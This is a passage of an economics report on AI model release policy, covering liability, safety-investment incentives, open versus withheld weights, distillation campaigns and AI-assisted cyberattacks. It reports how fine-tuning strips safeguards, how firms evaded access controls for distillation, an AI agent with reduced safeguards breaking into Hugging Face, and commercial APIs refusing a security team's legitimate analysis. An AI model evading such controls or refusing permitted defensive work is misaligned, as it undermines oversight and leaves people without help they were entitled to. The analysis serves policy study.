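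A developer can also restrict its model too much. It keeps the subscription income from hosting but would get little of what others gain from a release. Making the developer pay for harm doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. In the example of the three buyers, liability led the developer to refuse the marketing firm and raise its price. Society gained because this prevented fake reviews that would have done $120 of harm. If the harm had been only $30, the developer would have made the same choice and left society worse off.

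### How harm becomes a cost to the developer

A developer can lose money when its model causes harm. A court or regulator may make it pay (liability), the public may stop trusting it (reputation), and business customers who lose money when the model misbehaves may pay less for it. Bengio and colleagues think that reputational, legal and commercial constraints currently give leading AI companies an incentive to deploy their models safely, but that someone who stole a model would face none of these constraints.

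| Channel | Hosted model | Published weights | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | The developer has assets, and records of who did what | Responsibility is unclear, and the person who modified the model may be anonymous | Losses that are tiny for each victim, hard to trace or too large for anyone to pay |
| Reputation | Customers can leave | People may blame whoever modified the model | Harm that nobody connects with the developer |
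| Fees | Adapters pay less for a model that causes accidents | There may be no fee to reduce | Harm that the adapter doesn't bear |

At least one developer takes the risks of reputational damage and stricter regulation seriously. In its share filing, Anthropic warned that an incident could lead to both, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This isn't strong evidence about its safety spending, since companies list every risk they can think of when they sell shares.

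The filing also warned that an incident at any leading developer could hurt the whole industry's reputation. The developer responsible would bear only part of that harm, which weakens its incentive to be careful. If its accident costs the industry $10 billion in lost business, and it loses $4 billion of that, it will ignore the other $6 billion when it decides how much to spend on safety. Its rivals bear the rest, so each firm would like the others to be more careful than they are.

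Liability is also limited by how much the liable party can pay. Insurance raises that limit, but not by much. In October 2025 OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to a Financial Times report that relied on a person familiar with the policy. That is at most 1% of the cost of a $30 billion disaster. Anthropic told investors that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Investors expect to value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion, so it could pay far more than its insurer would, but its shares would fall sharply in a catastrophe that required it to pay. A small adapter would run out of money much sooner, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it less reason to prevent a large loss.

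Contracts between the developer and its customers affect which of them pays. Anthropic's contracts cap its liability, although the company isn't sure the caps are "enforceable or adequate" for claims about autonomous agents, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. If Alder agreed to such a cap and its tool recorded the wrong dose, Alder might have to cover most of a doctor's loss. The patient would not be a party to that contract. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that contracts divide losses between the provider and the firm that deploys its model but do nothing for the person harmed.

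The same work starts from the legal economist Steven Shavell's 1987 rule that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. When several parties can each reduce the harm, exempting one from liability will lead it to spend too little on doing so. Both firms can usually reduce the harm from a tuned model. The provider can test the model and refuse a dangerous training file, and the adapter knows what its product is for and which mistakes matter.

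When a marketing firm uses a model to write fake reviews, the developer bears none of the harm. Each shopper loses a few dollars and doesn't know which model wrote the review, so nobody sues and the developer's reputation doesn't suffer. The developer's fees make things worse, because the firm would pay more for a model that writes convincing fakes than for one that refuses.

### When the provider and the adapters both spend on safety

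Many harms do cost the adapter something. A travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking will lose some of them. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses this example to introduce a model of one provider and several competing adapters. Only the adapters lose money from accidents, but the provider can still gain from preventing them, because adapters will pay more for a safer model. The game has four stages:

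1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. Each adapter bargains separately with the provider over its fee.
3. Each adapter decides how much to spend on further safety training with its own data.
4. The adapters compete for customers.

Both kinds of training make accidents rarer. The provider's data is less relevant to any one adapter's product, but it benefits every adapter. In this example, the provider's contribution is the square root of the amount of its data (Tsoy calls this a transferability of 0.5). So 25 units of the provider's data reduce accidents as much as 5 units of an adapter's own, and 100 units as much as 10.

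Suppose there are 20 adapters, a unit of data costs everyone 1, and the provider and each adapter have equal bargaining power. The adapters pay by subscription. Tsoy's formulas then give 25 units as the provider's most profitable level and 100 as the best level for the industry, as long as the adapters are also spending on safety. (Both numbers include one free unit, for the safety the model had before any extra training.)

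Suppose each of 20 adapters wants the equivalent of 30 units and buys whatever the provider hasn't supplied. If the provider went from 25 units to 100, its costs would rise by 75 and each adapter would save 5. The adapters would save 100 in total, so the industry would gain 25. But the provider collects only half of the adapters' savings through its fees, so it would spend 75 to get 50. It therefore stops at 25 units.

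The adapters would be better off as a group if they paid the developer to spend more on safety. They don't, because each bargains alone, and only after the developer has spent its money. This is the hold-up problem again, except that here the developer invests first.

The table adds two other cases. In one, adapters pay per token, as Alder does. The fee raises the adapter's cost for each extra sale, so the provider can't extract as much and invests less. In the other, adapters use an open-weight model whose developer did no extra safety training.

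| Case | Provider's data | Each adapter's data | Safety reached | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the industry | 100 | 20 | 30 | 499 |
| Hosted, subscription fees | 25 | 25 | 30 | 524 |
| Hosted, token fees | 15 | 26 | 30 | 536 |
| Open weights, no extra safety training | 1 | 29 | 30 | 580 |

The token row assumes that the adapters' products are moderately similar. Safety is the same in every row because the adapters make up any shortfall, but the cost changes because 20 firms pay separately for work that the provider could have done once. The open-weight row is probably too pessimistic about real releases, since Meta and OpenAI both did safety work on their open models before publishing them.

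The shortfall does reduce safety when adapters spend nothing on it, which can happen if they bear little of the harm from accidents. The provider's safety work is then users' only protection, so an open-weight model with no safety training would leave them less safe than a hosted one.

Adapters that can switch to open-weight models can bargain for lower fees from a hosted provider, but Tsoy finds that the provider's safety spending doesn't change. The alternative lowers the amount that the provider and the adapter divide, without affecting how much an extra unit of safety data changes that amount.

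### Do competing adapters spend too much?

Tsoy finds that competition generally pushes adapters to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. A safer product has lower costs and takes customers from rivals, which is a gain for the adapter but not for the industry as a whole. With 20 adapters selling moderately similar products, and accident risk that halves each time the safety data doubles, adapters spend about 2.7 times the level that is most profitable for the industry. This is also about 8% more than the level that maximises profits and consumer benefits together.

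I wouldn't conclude from this that real adapters are too careful, because the calculation counts the money they lose from accidents but not the harm to the people involved. Tsoy includes that harm in an appendix, and it usually raises the best level of safety. But including it can lower the best level if training can't prevent most of the harm. Adapters spend less to run a business on a safer model, so they sell more, and more use brings more of the accidents that nobody can prevent.

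The model also leaves out catastrophes. It covers errors like bad advice and toxic replies, which happen in proportion to use and become steadily rarer as a firm adds training data, but rare disasters don't follow that pattern. The model doesn't cover customers who want the harmful output either, so it doesn't apply to the marketing firm or to people who strip an AI model's safeguards.

### Why making the provider pay may change little

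In Tsoy's model, shifting existing liability for accidents from the adapters to the provider has no effect on safety, even though the provider does too little.

Suppose an adapter pays the provider $20 for every thousand uses, and accidents cost the adapter another $10. The law now makes the provider pay $6 of that $10. The provider raises its fee to $26, so the adapter still pays $30 in total, including the remaining $4 of accident costs. The provider still keeps $20, and each unit of safety data is worth as much to the two of them as before.

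Liability has more effect when it covers losses that neither firm paid for before, such as a patient's uncompensated injury. If safety training can prevent most of those losses, both firms have a new reason to spend on it. If it can't, liability mainly makes the product more expensive, which shrinks the market and reduces spending on safety.

This result depends on the two firms dealing with each other directly. In this version of the model they bargain over the adapter's safety spending as well as the fee, because a liable provider wants to be sure that its customers are careful. A developer that publishes weights usually collects no fee and doesn't know who its adapters are. It couldn't pass the cost on or require adapters to be careful, so liability for what they do would act like a tax on publishing. That might be a good reason for or against such a rule, depending on how harmful the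 AI model is.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

Regulators can also set a minimum level of safety directly. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that this can make products less safe. They extended their earlier model of bargaining over revenue so that a developer and an adapter each choose how much to invest in performance and in safety. The developer chooses first, and the two firms share the revenue in fixed proportions.

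In their main example the firms split revenue equally. Suppose each point of safety brings in $1,000 of revenue, and adding *x* points costs a firm $10*x*². Each firm adds points until the next one would cost more than the $500 it receives, so each stops at 25 and the product reaches 50.

Now the regulator requires the adapter's finished product to score at least 40, which it already exceeds. The developer can now add nothing, knowing that the adapter has to reach 40 alone. The developer's share of the revenue from safety falls from $25,000 to $20,000, but it saves the $6,250 that its own 25 points cost, so it gains $1,250. The adapter raises the score only to 40, which is 10 points lower than it was without the rule.

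| Rule | Developer adds | Adapter adds | Final safety | Developer's profit from safety | Adapter's profit from safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | $18,750 | $18,750 |
| Finished product must reach 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| Finished product must reach 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | $30,000 | −$6,000 |
| Developer's model must reach 40 | 40 | 25 | 65 | $16,500 | $26,250 |
| Developer's model must reach 50, finished product 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | $25,000 | $25,000 |

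A floor of 40 lowers safety to 40 if it applies to the adapter and raises it to 65 if it applies to the developer. In this example, a floor on the adapter alone backfires when it is between 37.5 and 50. Below that range the developer prefers to keep investing, and above it the adapter has to exceed the old level, though it pays for all of the safety itself. (The adapter accepts the loss in the third row because it still earns $18,750 from performance.)

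Both firms do better under the rule in the bottom row than with no rule. Each would like the other to invest more, but neither can trust the other's promise to do so, and the rule makes those promises binding.

Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs are quadratic, as they are here, and both firms would invest in performance and safety without regulation, then some weak floor on the adapter backfires. They also simulated cases where the firms could renegotiate their revenue shares after learning about the rule. Some rules still backfired, but rules that applied only to the developer never did.

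### Why Tsoy finds no backfiring

In Tsoy's model, a safety floor for the adapters never reduces anyone's safety spending. With the earlier numbers, a floor of 25 changes nothing because the adapters already reach 30. A floor of 35 makes each adapter buy 5 more units, and the provider stays at 25.

Tsoy attributes the difference to the simpler costs in the other model and to the absence of competition and bargaining over fees. I think two features explain most of the difference. In Tsoy's model, adapters make up any shortfall in safety even without a rule, so a rule gives the provider no new chance to leave the work to them. Leaving it to them also lowers the fees they will agree to, because they have to spend more on safety. In the backfiring model, an adapter without a rule adds the same 25 points whatever the developer does, and the developer's share of revenue stays the same however little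 it contributes.

Real hosted models seem to be somewhere in between. Alder would lose customers over bad notes, so it would have to fix a problem that OpenAI left. But OpenAI doesn't negotiate with Alder, so Alder's extra spending wouldn't lower the fee it pays. OpenAI would notice only if Alder and firms like it bought less.

The two models also predict different effects from audits. If a regulator required the provider to reach 49 units in Tsoy's example, the adapters would each cut their own data from 25 to 23. Total costs would fall from 524 to 508, but the products would be no safer. In the backfiring model, the same kind of rule makes the product safer because the adapter doesn't cut back. Researchers could test which model is closer to the truth by checking whether adapters spend less on testing after a provider releases a noticeably safer model.

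Both models assume that an adapter can only add to the provider's safety work, but Henderson and colleagues found that even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. If tuning erased half of the provider's contribution in Tsoy's example, the provider's most profitable level of safety work would fall from 25 units to about 6, and the best level for the industry would fall from 100 to 25. Developers have less reason to do safety work that doesn't survive tuning. A host's test of the finished model is then more valuable, because it happens after any damage from tuning.

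### Does openness make models safer?

This section has so far covered only how publishing a model weakens the developer's reasons and ability to prevent harm. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make a serious argument on the other side, that AI systems' abilities are growing much faster than people's capacity to check what the systems do, and that open weights would help to close the gap.

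They describe two ways this could happen. First, anyone with the weights can attack the model, study its internal workings and repeat a published safety test, and no company's safety team can match the number and variety of people who might do so. Second, people run open models in many industries, languages and legal systems, and each use can reveal a fault that the developer's own customers would never have encountered.

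They also doubt that closed weights prevent much misuse, because they think determined attackers can already get what they want from hosted models through trick prompts or by copying a model through its outputs. Outsiders can't check a closed developer's safety claims, and developers that race each other have a reason to cut corners on safety. They accept that openness could make the worst cases worse and call the net effect "an empirical question", but they expect openness to do more good than harm because the large majority of users mean well.

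The concern about unchecked claims is a strong one, since customers cannot check how developers screen tuning jobs. Much of what researchers know about how easily safeguards can be removed also comes from experiments on open-weight models, which nobody could stop them from retraining.

But outsiders can find faults in hosted models too, as Henderson and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 Turbo. So the benefit of publishing a model's weights is the extra scrutiny this allows, such as study of the model's internals. Developers could get some of that scrutiny by giving the weights to selected auditors instead.

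People who hold a model's weights may never install a correction, so finding a fault doesn't ensure that it gets fixed. Bengio and colleagues add that products built on an open model inherit its flaws, and that attackers may be able to use the open model to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

Varied uses of a model help only if someone hears about the faults they reveal. If Birch's model makes a strange mistake with a patient's notes, Meta and others will learn of it only if Birch reports it. A host can look for the same mistake across thousands of customers.

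Another part of Catalini and colleagues' paper gives a reason to doubt their optimism. They argue that firms spend too little on checking AI systems because each firm pays the full cost of its checks while most of the benefit goes to others. A volunteer who spends a month testing a free model is in the same position. Some people still do this work to build a reputation or publish research, but they will tend to choose popular models and interesting flaws over dull and expensive ones.

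Harm depends on what the worst users do, as with the diesel pickups, not just on how many users mean well. This paper offers thin evidence that attackers easily get around closed models' safeguards, citing the posts of one well-known jailbreaker (someone who writes prompts that defeat safeguards). Such a prompt is also less useful to an attacker than a modified copy of a model, since the host can block the prompt or close the account.

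The more extra misuse a release causes, the more accidental harm scrutiny has to prevent to offset it. Suppose a hosted model's accidental faults cost society $40 million a year and misuse costs $10 million, and publishing the weights doubles the misuse. Scrutiny then has to prevent a quarter of the accidental harm to keep total harm from rising. If only half of the model's users install corrections, people have to find and fix the faults behind half of the accidental harm. This seems achievable for a model that can write marketing copy and little else. For a model that could help someone make a weapon, the added misuse could easily exceed all the accidental harm, and then fixing every fault would not make up for it.

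Researchers could estimate parts of this for a model that already has open weights. They could count how many of its known faults outsiders found, and compare downloads of the original and corrected versions.

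## Whom withheld weights delay

Withholding a model's weights prevents harm only by people who can't get a comparable model another way. A teenager who wants help breaking into a school's network may depend on whatever is free to download. A foreign intelligence agency could steal the weights, copy the model through its outputs or train its own. Small hospitals and volunteer programmers could use the same abilities to find and fix weaknesses, but they may have as few alternatives as the teenager. Withholding weights may therefore slow down defenders more than attackers.

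### Three groups and four policies

Daniel Commey works out when this happens in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, which compares ways of supplying a finished model that is useful for both attack and defence. Three groups would use it:

- **Sophisticated attackers**, such as intelligence agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if the developer withholds the model.
- **Opportunistic attackers** have little money or skill, and more of them act when access is cheap and easy.
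- **Defenders** are the many firms, public bodies and volunteers that protect computer systems.

The developer can choose among four policies:

- **Controlled access:** it hosts the model or limits it to approved users.
- **Defender-first release:** it gives selected defenders early access and publishes the weights later.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** it publishes the weights at once, with default safeguards.
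- **Minimally restricted open weights:** it publishes the weights at once, with few safeguards.

Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove safeguards from published weights, which fits the evidence on retraining. The only effects of safeguards are therefore to deter some opportunistic attackers and hinder some defenders.

Under controlled access, sophisticated attackers and defenders each find a substitute at a random time. Commey gives each group a yearly rate, and the average wait is one divided by that rate, so a rate of 4 means a wait of three months. When a group can try several routes, their rates are added together. Suppose an attacker would need two years on average to steal the weights (a rate of 0.5) and one year to copy the model through its outputs (a rate of 1). The combined rate is 1.5, so the average wait is eight months. Preventing theft entirely would lengthen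 the average wait only to a year.

### Who waits longer

If a group finds substitutes at a rate of *λ*, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is *e*^(−*λt*). This is also the chance that an immediate release would have given it something it lacked. The table uses Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, and a rate close to zero for opportunistic attackers.

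| Group | Average wait | Has a substitute after one year | Has access after one year only because of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 13 months | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 17 months | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Very long | Almost none | Almost all |

Withholding delays defenders more than sophisticated attackers whenever the attackers' rate is higher. The same condition holds for total time with access. Someone who finds a substitute at time *T* has access from then on, which is worth *e*^(−*ρT*) ÷ *ρ* today if *ρ* is the rate at which society discounts the future. Averaged over all possible waits, this comes to

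*λ* ÷ (*ρ* × (*λ* + *ρ*))

which rises with *λ*. Commey sets *ρ* at 0.35, so harm a year from now counts about 70% as much as harm today. Sophisticated attackers under controlled access then get 73% of the access they would have had with immediate release, and defenders get 67%.

The condition fails when defenders can find substitutes faster than attackers. If defenders find them at a rate of 1.5 a year and attackers at 0.2, release adds nearly four times as much capability to attackers as to defenders after a year. Release can also help attackers more when they make better use of the model, even if they would have found a substitute sooner than defenders.

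This condition alone isn't enough for a developer to decide whether to publish the weights, because it leaves out opportunistic attackers. Even if every intelligence agency already had a substitute, publishing the weights would still give nearly the whole capability to people who had none.

### When release beats control

Commey first assumes that harm rises in proportion to what attackers can do. Suppose sophisticated attackers would cause $100 million of harm in every year that they had the capability. If the developer published the weights, that harm would start at once and add up to 100 ÷ *ρ*, in millions of today's dollars. If it withheld them, the harm would start only when the attackers found a substitute. The delay saves

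100 ÷ (*λ* + *ρ*)

With an average wait of one year, this is $74 million. With a wait of three months, it is $23 million.

The other effects of release are that defenders and ordinary users gain, opportunistic attackers do more harm, and nobody can recall the weights if something goes wrong. If these effects add up to a net gain of *B*, release is better when *B* is greater than the saving from delay, which is when the attackers' rate is above 100 ÷ *B* − *ρ*.

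| Net gain from release, apart from sophisticated attackers | Release is better if their average wait is below |
|---|---|
| Zero or less | Never better |
| $40 million | 6 months |
| $80 million | 13 months |
| $200 million | 6.7 years |
| $300 million | Always better |

If the attackers already have a substitute, withholding the weights prevents none of the harm they would cause, and release is better whenever *B* is positive. This is the calculation's most favorable case for open weights, but *B* could still easily be negative for a model that would mostly attract casual criminals.

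### A head start for defenders

A developer could avoid some of this trade-off by letting defenders use the model first. Defenders need enough time to build protections with it before attackers catch up or the developer publishes the weights.

Suppose defenders deploy protection at a rate of 0.5, or after two years on average. Attackers find substitutes at a rate of 4, or after three months, and the developer publishes the weights after one year. Calculating the defenders' chance of finishing first takes two steps:

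1. The two rates add up to 4.5, so the chance that at least one side finishes within the year is 1 − *e*^(−4.5), or 98.9%.
2. When one side finishes first, the chance that it is the defenders is 0.5 ÷ 4.5, or one in nine.

Multiplying the two gives 11.0%. With an unlimited head start, the chance would still be 11.1%. If defenders worked twice as fast, it would be about 20% with the same one-year window. The table compares this case with one that uses Commey's illustrative rates, under which defenders take about five months and attackers about 13.

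| Length of head start | Slow defenders, fast attackers | Commey's illustrative rates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8% | 42% |
| 1 year | 11% | 70% |
| No limit | 11% | 72% |

These are the chances for one typical defender, and they leave out leaks from the chosen partners and fixes that don't work.

Anthropic similarly limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. It later brought some of the same abilities to the public in Claude Fable, a hosted model, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the hardest simulated network built by the UK's AI Security Institute in every completed run. Both models were far better than Mythos Preview at finding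 ways in. The head start from Mythos Preview alone therefore lasted at most about eight months against anyone who could get OpenAI's models to carry out such attacks. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards for its tests, so this would not have been easy for others.

Defenders often lose time between learning of a weakness and fixing it. In late October 2026, AI-assisted research found two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of the world's websites depend on, and governments and companies rushed to update their systems, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. A fix protects only the sites that install it. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks AI-assisted reports of software flaws and passes them to defenders. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone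 fixes those flaws, which a developer would need to choose a window.

### What the illustrative numbers give

Commey also builds a fuller version, in which a large gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionate harm. The inputs are assumptions chosen to illustrate how the parts interact. The table shows welfare under each policy with the baseline inputs, and how often each policy was best across 2,048 other combinations of inputs.

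| Policy | Baseline welfare | Best in |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first release, with a 1.72-year window | −1.067 | 31.3% of combinations |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The baseline figures are all negative because assumed harm exceeds assumed benefits, and only the differences between them matter. The 1.72-year window isn't a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed.

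Safeguards are worth about 0.84 in the baseline, although sophisticated attackers can remove them. They deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, which is worth 1.10, and they make an irreversible loss less severe. But they also obstruct some defensive work and reduce other benefits. Commey's formulas imply that safeguards would still be worthwhile if they deterred only about 14% of opportunistic misuse. The 62% looks optimistic, because unskilled attackers can download a copy whose safeguards someone else has removed. But 14% seems achievable, since some people won't know where to look or won't bother.

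The same formulas show how much depends on the attackers' alternatives. Every other input here keeps its baseline value.

| Sophisticated attackers' average wait for a substitute | Controlled access | Safeguarded open weights |
|---|---|---|
| They never find one | −0.50 | −1.11 |
| 3 years | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| 6 months | −1.66 | −1.11 |
| They already have one | −1.95 | −1.11 |

Immediate release with safeguards is better than controlled access if attackers would need less than about three years. But if opportunistic misuse cost 58% more than Commey assumes, controlled access would be better even at the baseline wait of 13 months.

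Commey set a range for each of 13 inputs and spread 2,048 combinations evenly across those ranges. Safeguarded open weights came out best in 43.6% of the combinations, but that figure isn't the probability that the policy is right, because nobody knows how likely each combination is.

The shares also depend heavily on the ranges. Controlled access won 7.7% of the time with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones, where it almost tied with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. Within the main design, it won 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the highest quarter. The winner led by less than 0.01 in 6.9% of combinations.

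Commey assumes that open weights have larger everyday benefits, such as privacy and competition, than controlled access. This favours release throughout, because the main design varies the size of the advantage but never reverses it. Controlled access won 31.5% of the time when the advantage was in the lowest quarter of its range and 6.5% of the time when it was in the highest quarter.

### Copying a hosted model through its outputs

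One way to find a substitute is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In a September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

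The agencies say the firms got round controls on hosted access by using a grey market of intermediaries, called "transfer stations", that hide where a request comes from. The firms also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. When a provider blocked one route, their software switched automatically to another. Engadget notes that xAI also trained on OpenAI's outputs, so Chinese firms aren't the only ones to train on a competitor's.

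The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to firms breaking terms of use to take restricted abilities on a huge scale, and they describe these campaigns as the core of the firms' development strategy.

The agencies say that distillation makes development "significantly shorter" but don't say by how many months. Without that figure, nobody can work out how much distillation increases the rate at which attackers find substitutes.

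A distilled model can also reach people who could never have copied the original. The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable to train Kimi K3. Moonshot began hosting Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. If the allegation is right, some of Fable's abilities reached a model that anyone can download, even though Anthropic kept Fable's weights private. Few people, however, have the computers to run Kimi K3.

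This exposes a weakness in Commey's calculation, which treats each group's search as separate, whereas a rival's open release gives everyone a substitute on the same day. In the baseline, controlled access keeps opportunistic misuse low permanently, a benefit of 0.60 compared with safeguarded open weights. If another developer published a comparable model with similar safeguards after an average of one year, that benefit would shrink to about 0.16. The gains from releasing the first model would also shrink, because defenders could use the rival's, so one developer's decision would matter much less.

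Providers can make distillation harder, but doing so can harm honest customers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the signs the agencies tell providers to look for, including round-the-clock use without normal idle periods. Providers can send a suspected copier to a weaker model without telling it. A firm that runs automated jobs all night could show a similar pattern, and if a provider wrongly suspected it, the firm would get worse answers without knowing why.

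The US government's help against distillation may be limited. In April 2026 the White House promised to share information about distillation campaigns and help companies coordinate. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, called these commitments underwhelming and described one case that involved 100,000 queries to Google's Gemini.

### Which models attackers use

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers have adopted automated tools, such as Artex, that security testers built to probe their clients' systems. They run these tools with what the NCSC calls "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

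Attackers use both hosted and downloadable models. Withholding weights doesn't stop criminals who can buy stolen or resold access to a hosted model, and a host's controls don't affect criminals who download one. The NCSC hasn't said how many attacks used each route. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* cites a security firm that found 10,848 services running ARTEX-like tools on 8,105 machines, but this count doesn't show which AI models they call.

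A host has a chance to find and close resold accounts, but price may push attackers towards open models anyway. Commey cites AI Security Institute estimates that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses that attackers are exploiting are new, and ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. Withholding the newest models would therefore do little to stop the current attacks, which attackers can already carry out with available models. It could still matter for attacks on well-defended networks. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, failed every attempt at the simulated network that both Astra models solved, and the best open models trail the closed ones in cybersecurity by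 several months.

The distinction between opportunistic and sophisticated attackers is also becoming less clear. In 2026 Anthropic analysed malicious use of its hosted models and found that carrying out every stage of a cyberattack no longer takes the most technically skilled people. Attackers who were once opportunistic, in Commey's terms, can now do some of the harm he attributes to sophisticated ones. If they still can't easily find a substitute for a withheld model, withholding it prevents more harm than it used to.

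### The case for withholding

An attacker needs to find only one weakness, while a defender has to protect against all of them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* adds that AI tools are still too unreliable for defenders to trust them with the systems attackers most want to reach, and that early polling of experts suggests attackers will have an advantage in the short term. The NCSC's David Chismon predicts something similar. If they are right, giving both sides the same model helps attackers more at first.

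A developer can publish withheld weights later but can't take back published ones. Safety tests offer only limited reassurance. The machine learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic said that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. Withholding weights may delay programmes like these most, because they have serious aims but fewer ways to get a substitute than a great power has.

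Özcan and colleagues warn that the lack of a catastrophe so far isn't evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. They would still let developers publish models that pass a rigorous assessment.

This case lacks an estimate of the harm done by people who would act only if the weights were public. Developers usually don't specify which attackers they have in mind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* proposes describing them by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Researchers could then recruit people who match one such description, give some of them the model under review and others the best model already public, and compare how far each group gets in a safe version of the harmful task. They would also need to find out how many such people want to do harm, which is much harder.

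### The case for release

Supporters of release argue that governments should restrict a general-purpose technology only when they have good evidence of an unacceptable risk. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) accepts that open models are easier to misuse and impossible to withdraw, but argues that keeping them behind the frontier would leave everyone dependent on a few firms. It adds that society has other protections. Banks can block payments, software firms can fix weaknesses, and sellers of synthetic DNA can screen their customers.

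Part of that argument has weakened since August 2025, when it rested on the claim that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. The NCSC now reports faster and cheaper attacks, and the hosted models of late 2026 can break into a simulated network that earlier models could not.

An incident in July 2026 offers better support. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the company's security team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with models behind commercial APIs. The APIs blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The team completed the analysis by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. Z.AI, which made GLM-5.2, is one of the firms the US agencies accuse of distillation.

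The attacker was an internal model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards. Commey cautions that the incident doesn't show that publishing weights would have prevented the attack, or how often hosted models refuse legitimate defenders. A provider could solve the problem without publishing weights by setting up an emergency mode for verified security teams.

To support their case, advocates of release would need to measure how much extra protection defenders install because the weights are public, and how soon they install it. Download counts don't measure this. Security agencies could record when each organisation gets a model, when it uses the model to find a weakness and when it installs the fix. They could record the same dates for organisations limited to hosted access, and count the requests that providers refuse. The comparison would be hardest to apply to biology, where a defence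 may be a vaccine that takes far longer to make and distribute than a software update.

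## Legal responsibility for a modified model

No matter how a developer supplies its model, an adapter may change it in a way that injures someone. A court then has to decide whether the developer, the adapter or neither is liable. Judges have faced much the same question for decades in cases about machines that buyers altered.

### The meat grinder without its guard

A manufacturer is normally liable for injuries caused by dangers that a product had when it left the factory, but usually not for injuries caused by a buyer's substantial alteration. American states differ on how much this rule protects a manufacturer that could have foreseen the alteration.

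New York's highest court considered a manufacturer's responsibility for a modified product in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998). Hobart made a meat grinder with a safety guard in 1961. Someone at the grocery store that owned it removed the guard, and a 17-year-old employee, Luis Liriano, lost his hand. Hobart knew that owners were removing the guards and began putting warnings on its grinders in 1962, but this one had none.

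The removal of the guard ruled out a design-defect claim against Hobart, because New York law doesn't require makers to build guards that nobody can take off. But the court held that a maker that knows owners are making a dangerous change may still have to warn users about it. The jury assigned 5% of the responsibility to Hobart and 95% to the store.

Some courts expect makers to guard against foreseeable misuse. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, quote a 1995 Ohio ruling that a design can be defective if it fails to prevent such misuse.

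Developers know that people fine-tune the refusals out of published models, so that change is foreseeable too. A warning on the download page would help Birch avoid weakening its model's safeguards by accident, but it wouldn't stop someone who wants to remove them. A court that followed the Ohio approach would probably decide the case on whether the developer could have designed the model better. No known defence survives much retraining, so the realistic alternatives would be to filter the training data or keep the weights private.

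### The EU's one-third threshold

In the EU, the AI Act gives firms duties such as documenting and testing their models, while separate liability rules determine who must compensate an injured person.

Most of the Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider", which is normally the developer. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an adapter also counts as a provider if it significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), regulators judge this case by case, but generally presume a significant change if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train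 the original.

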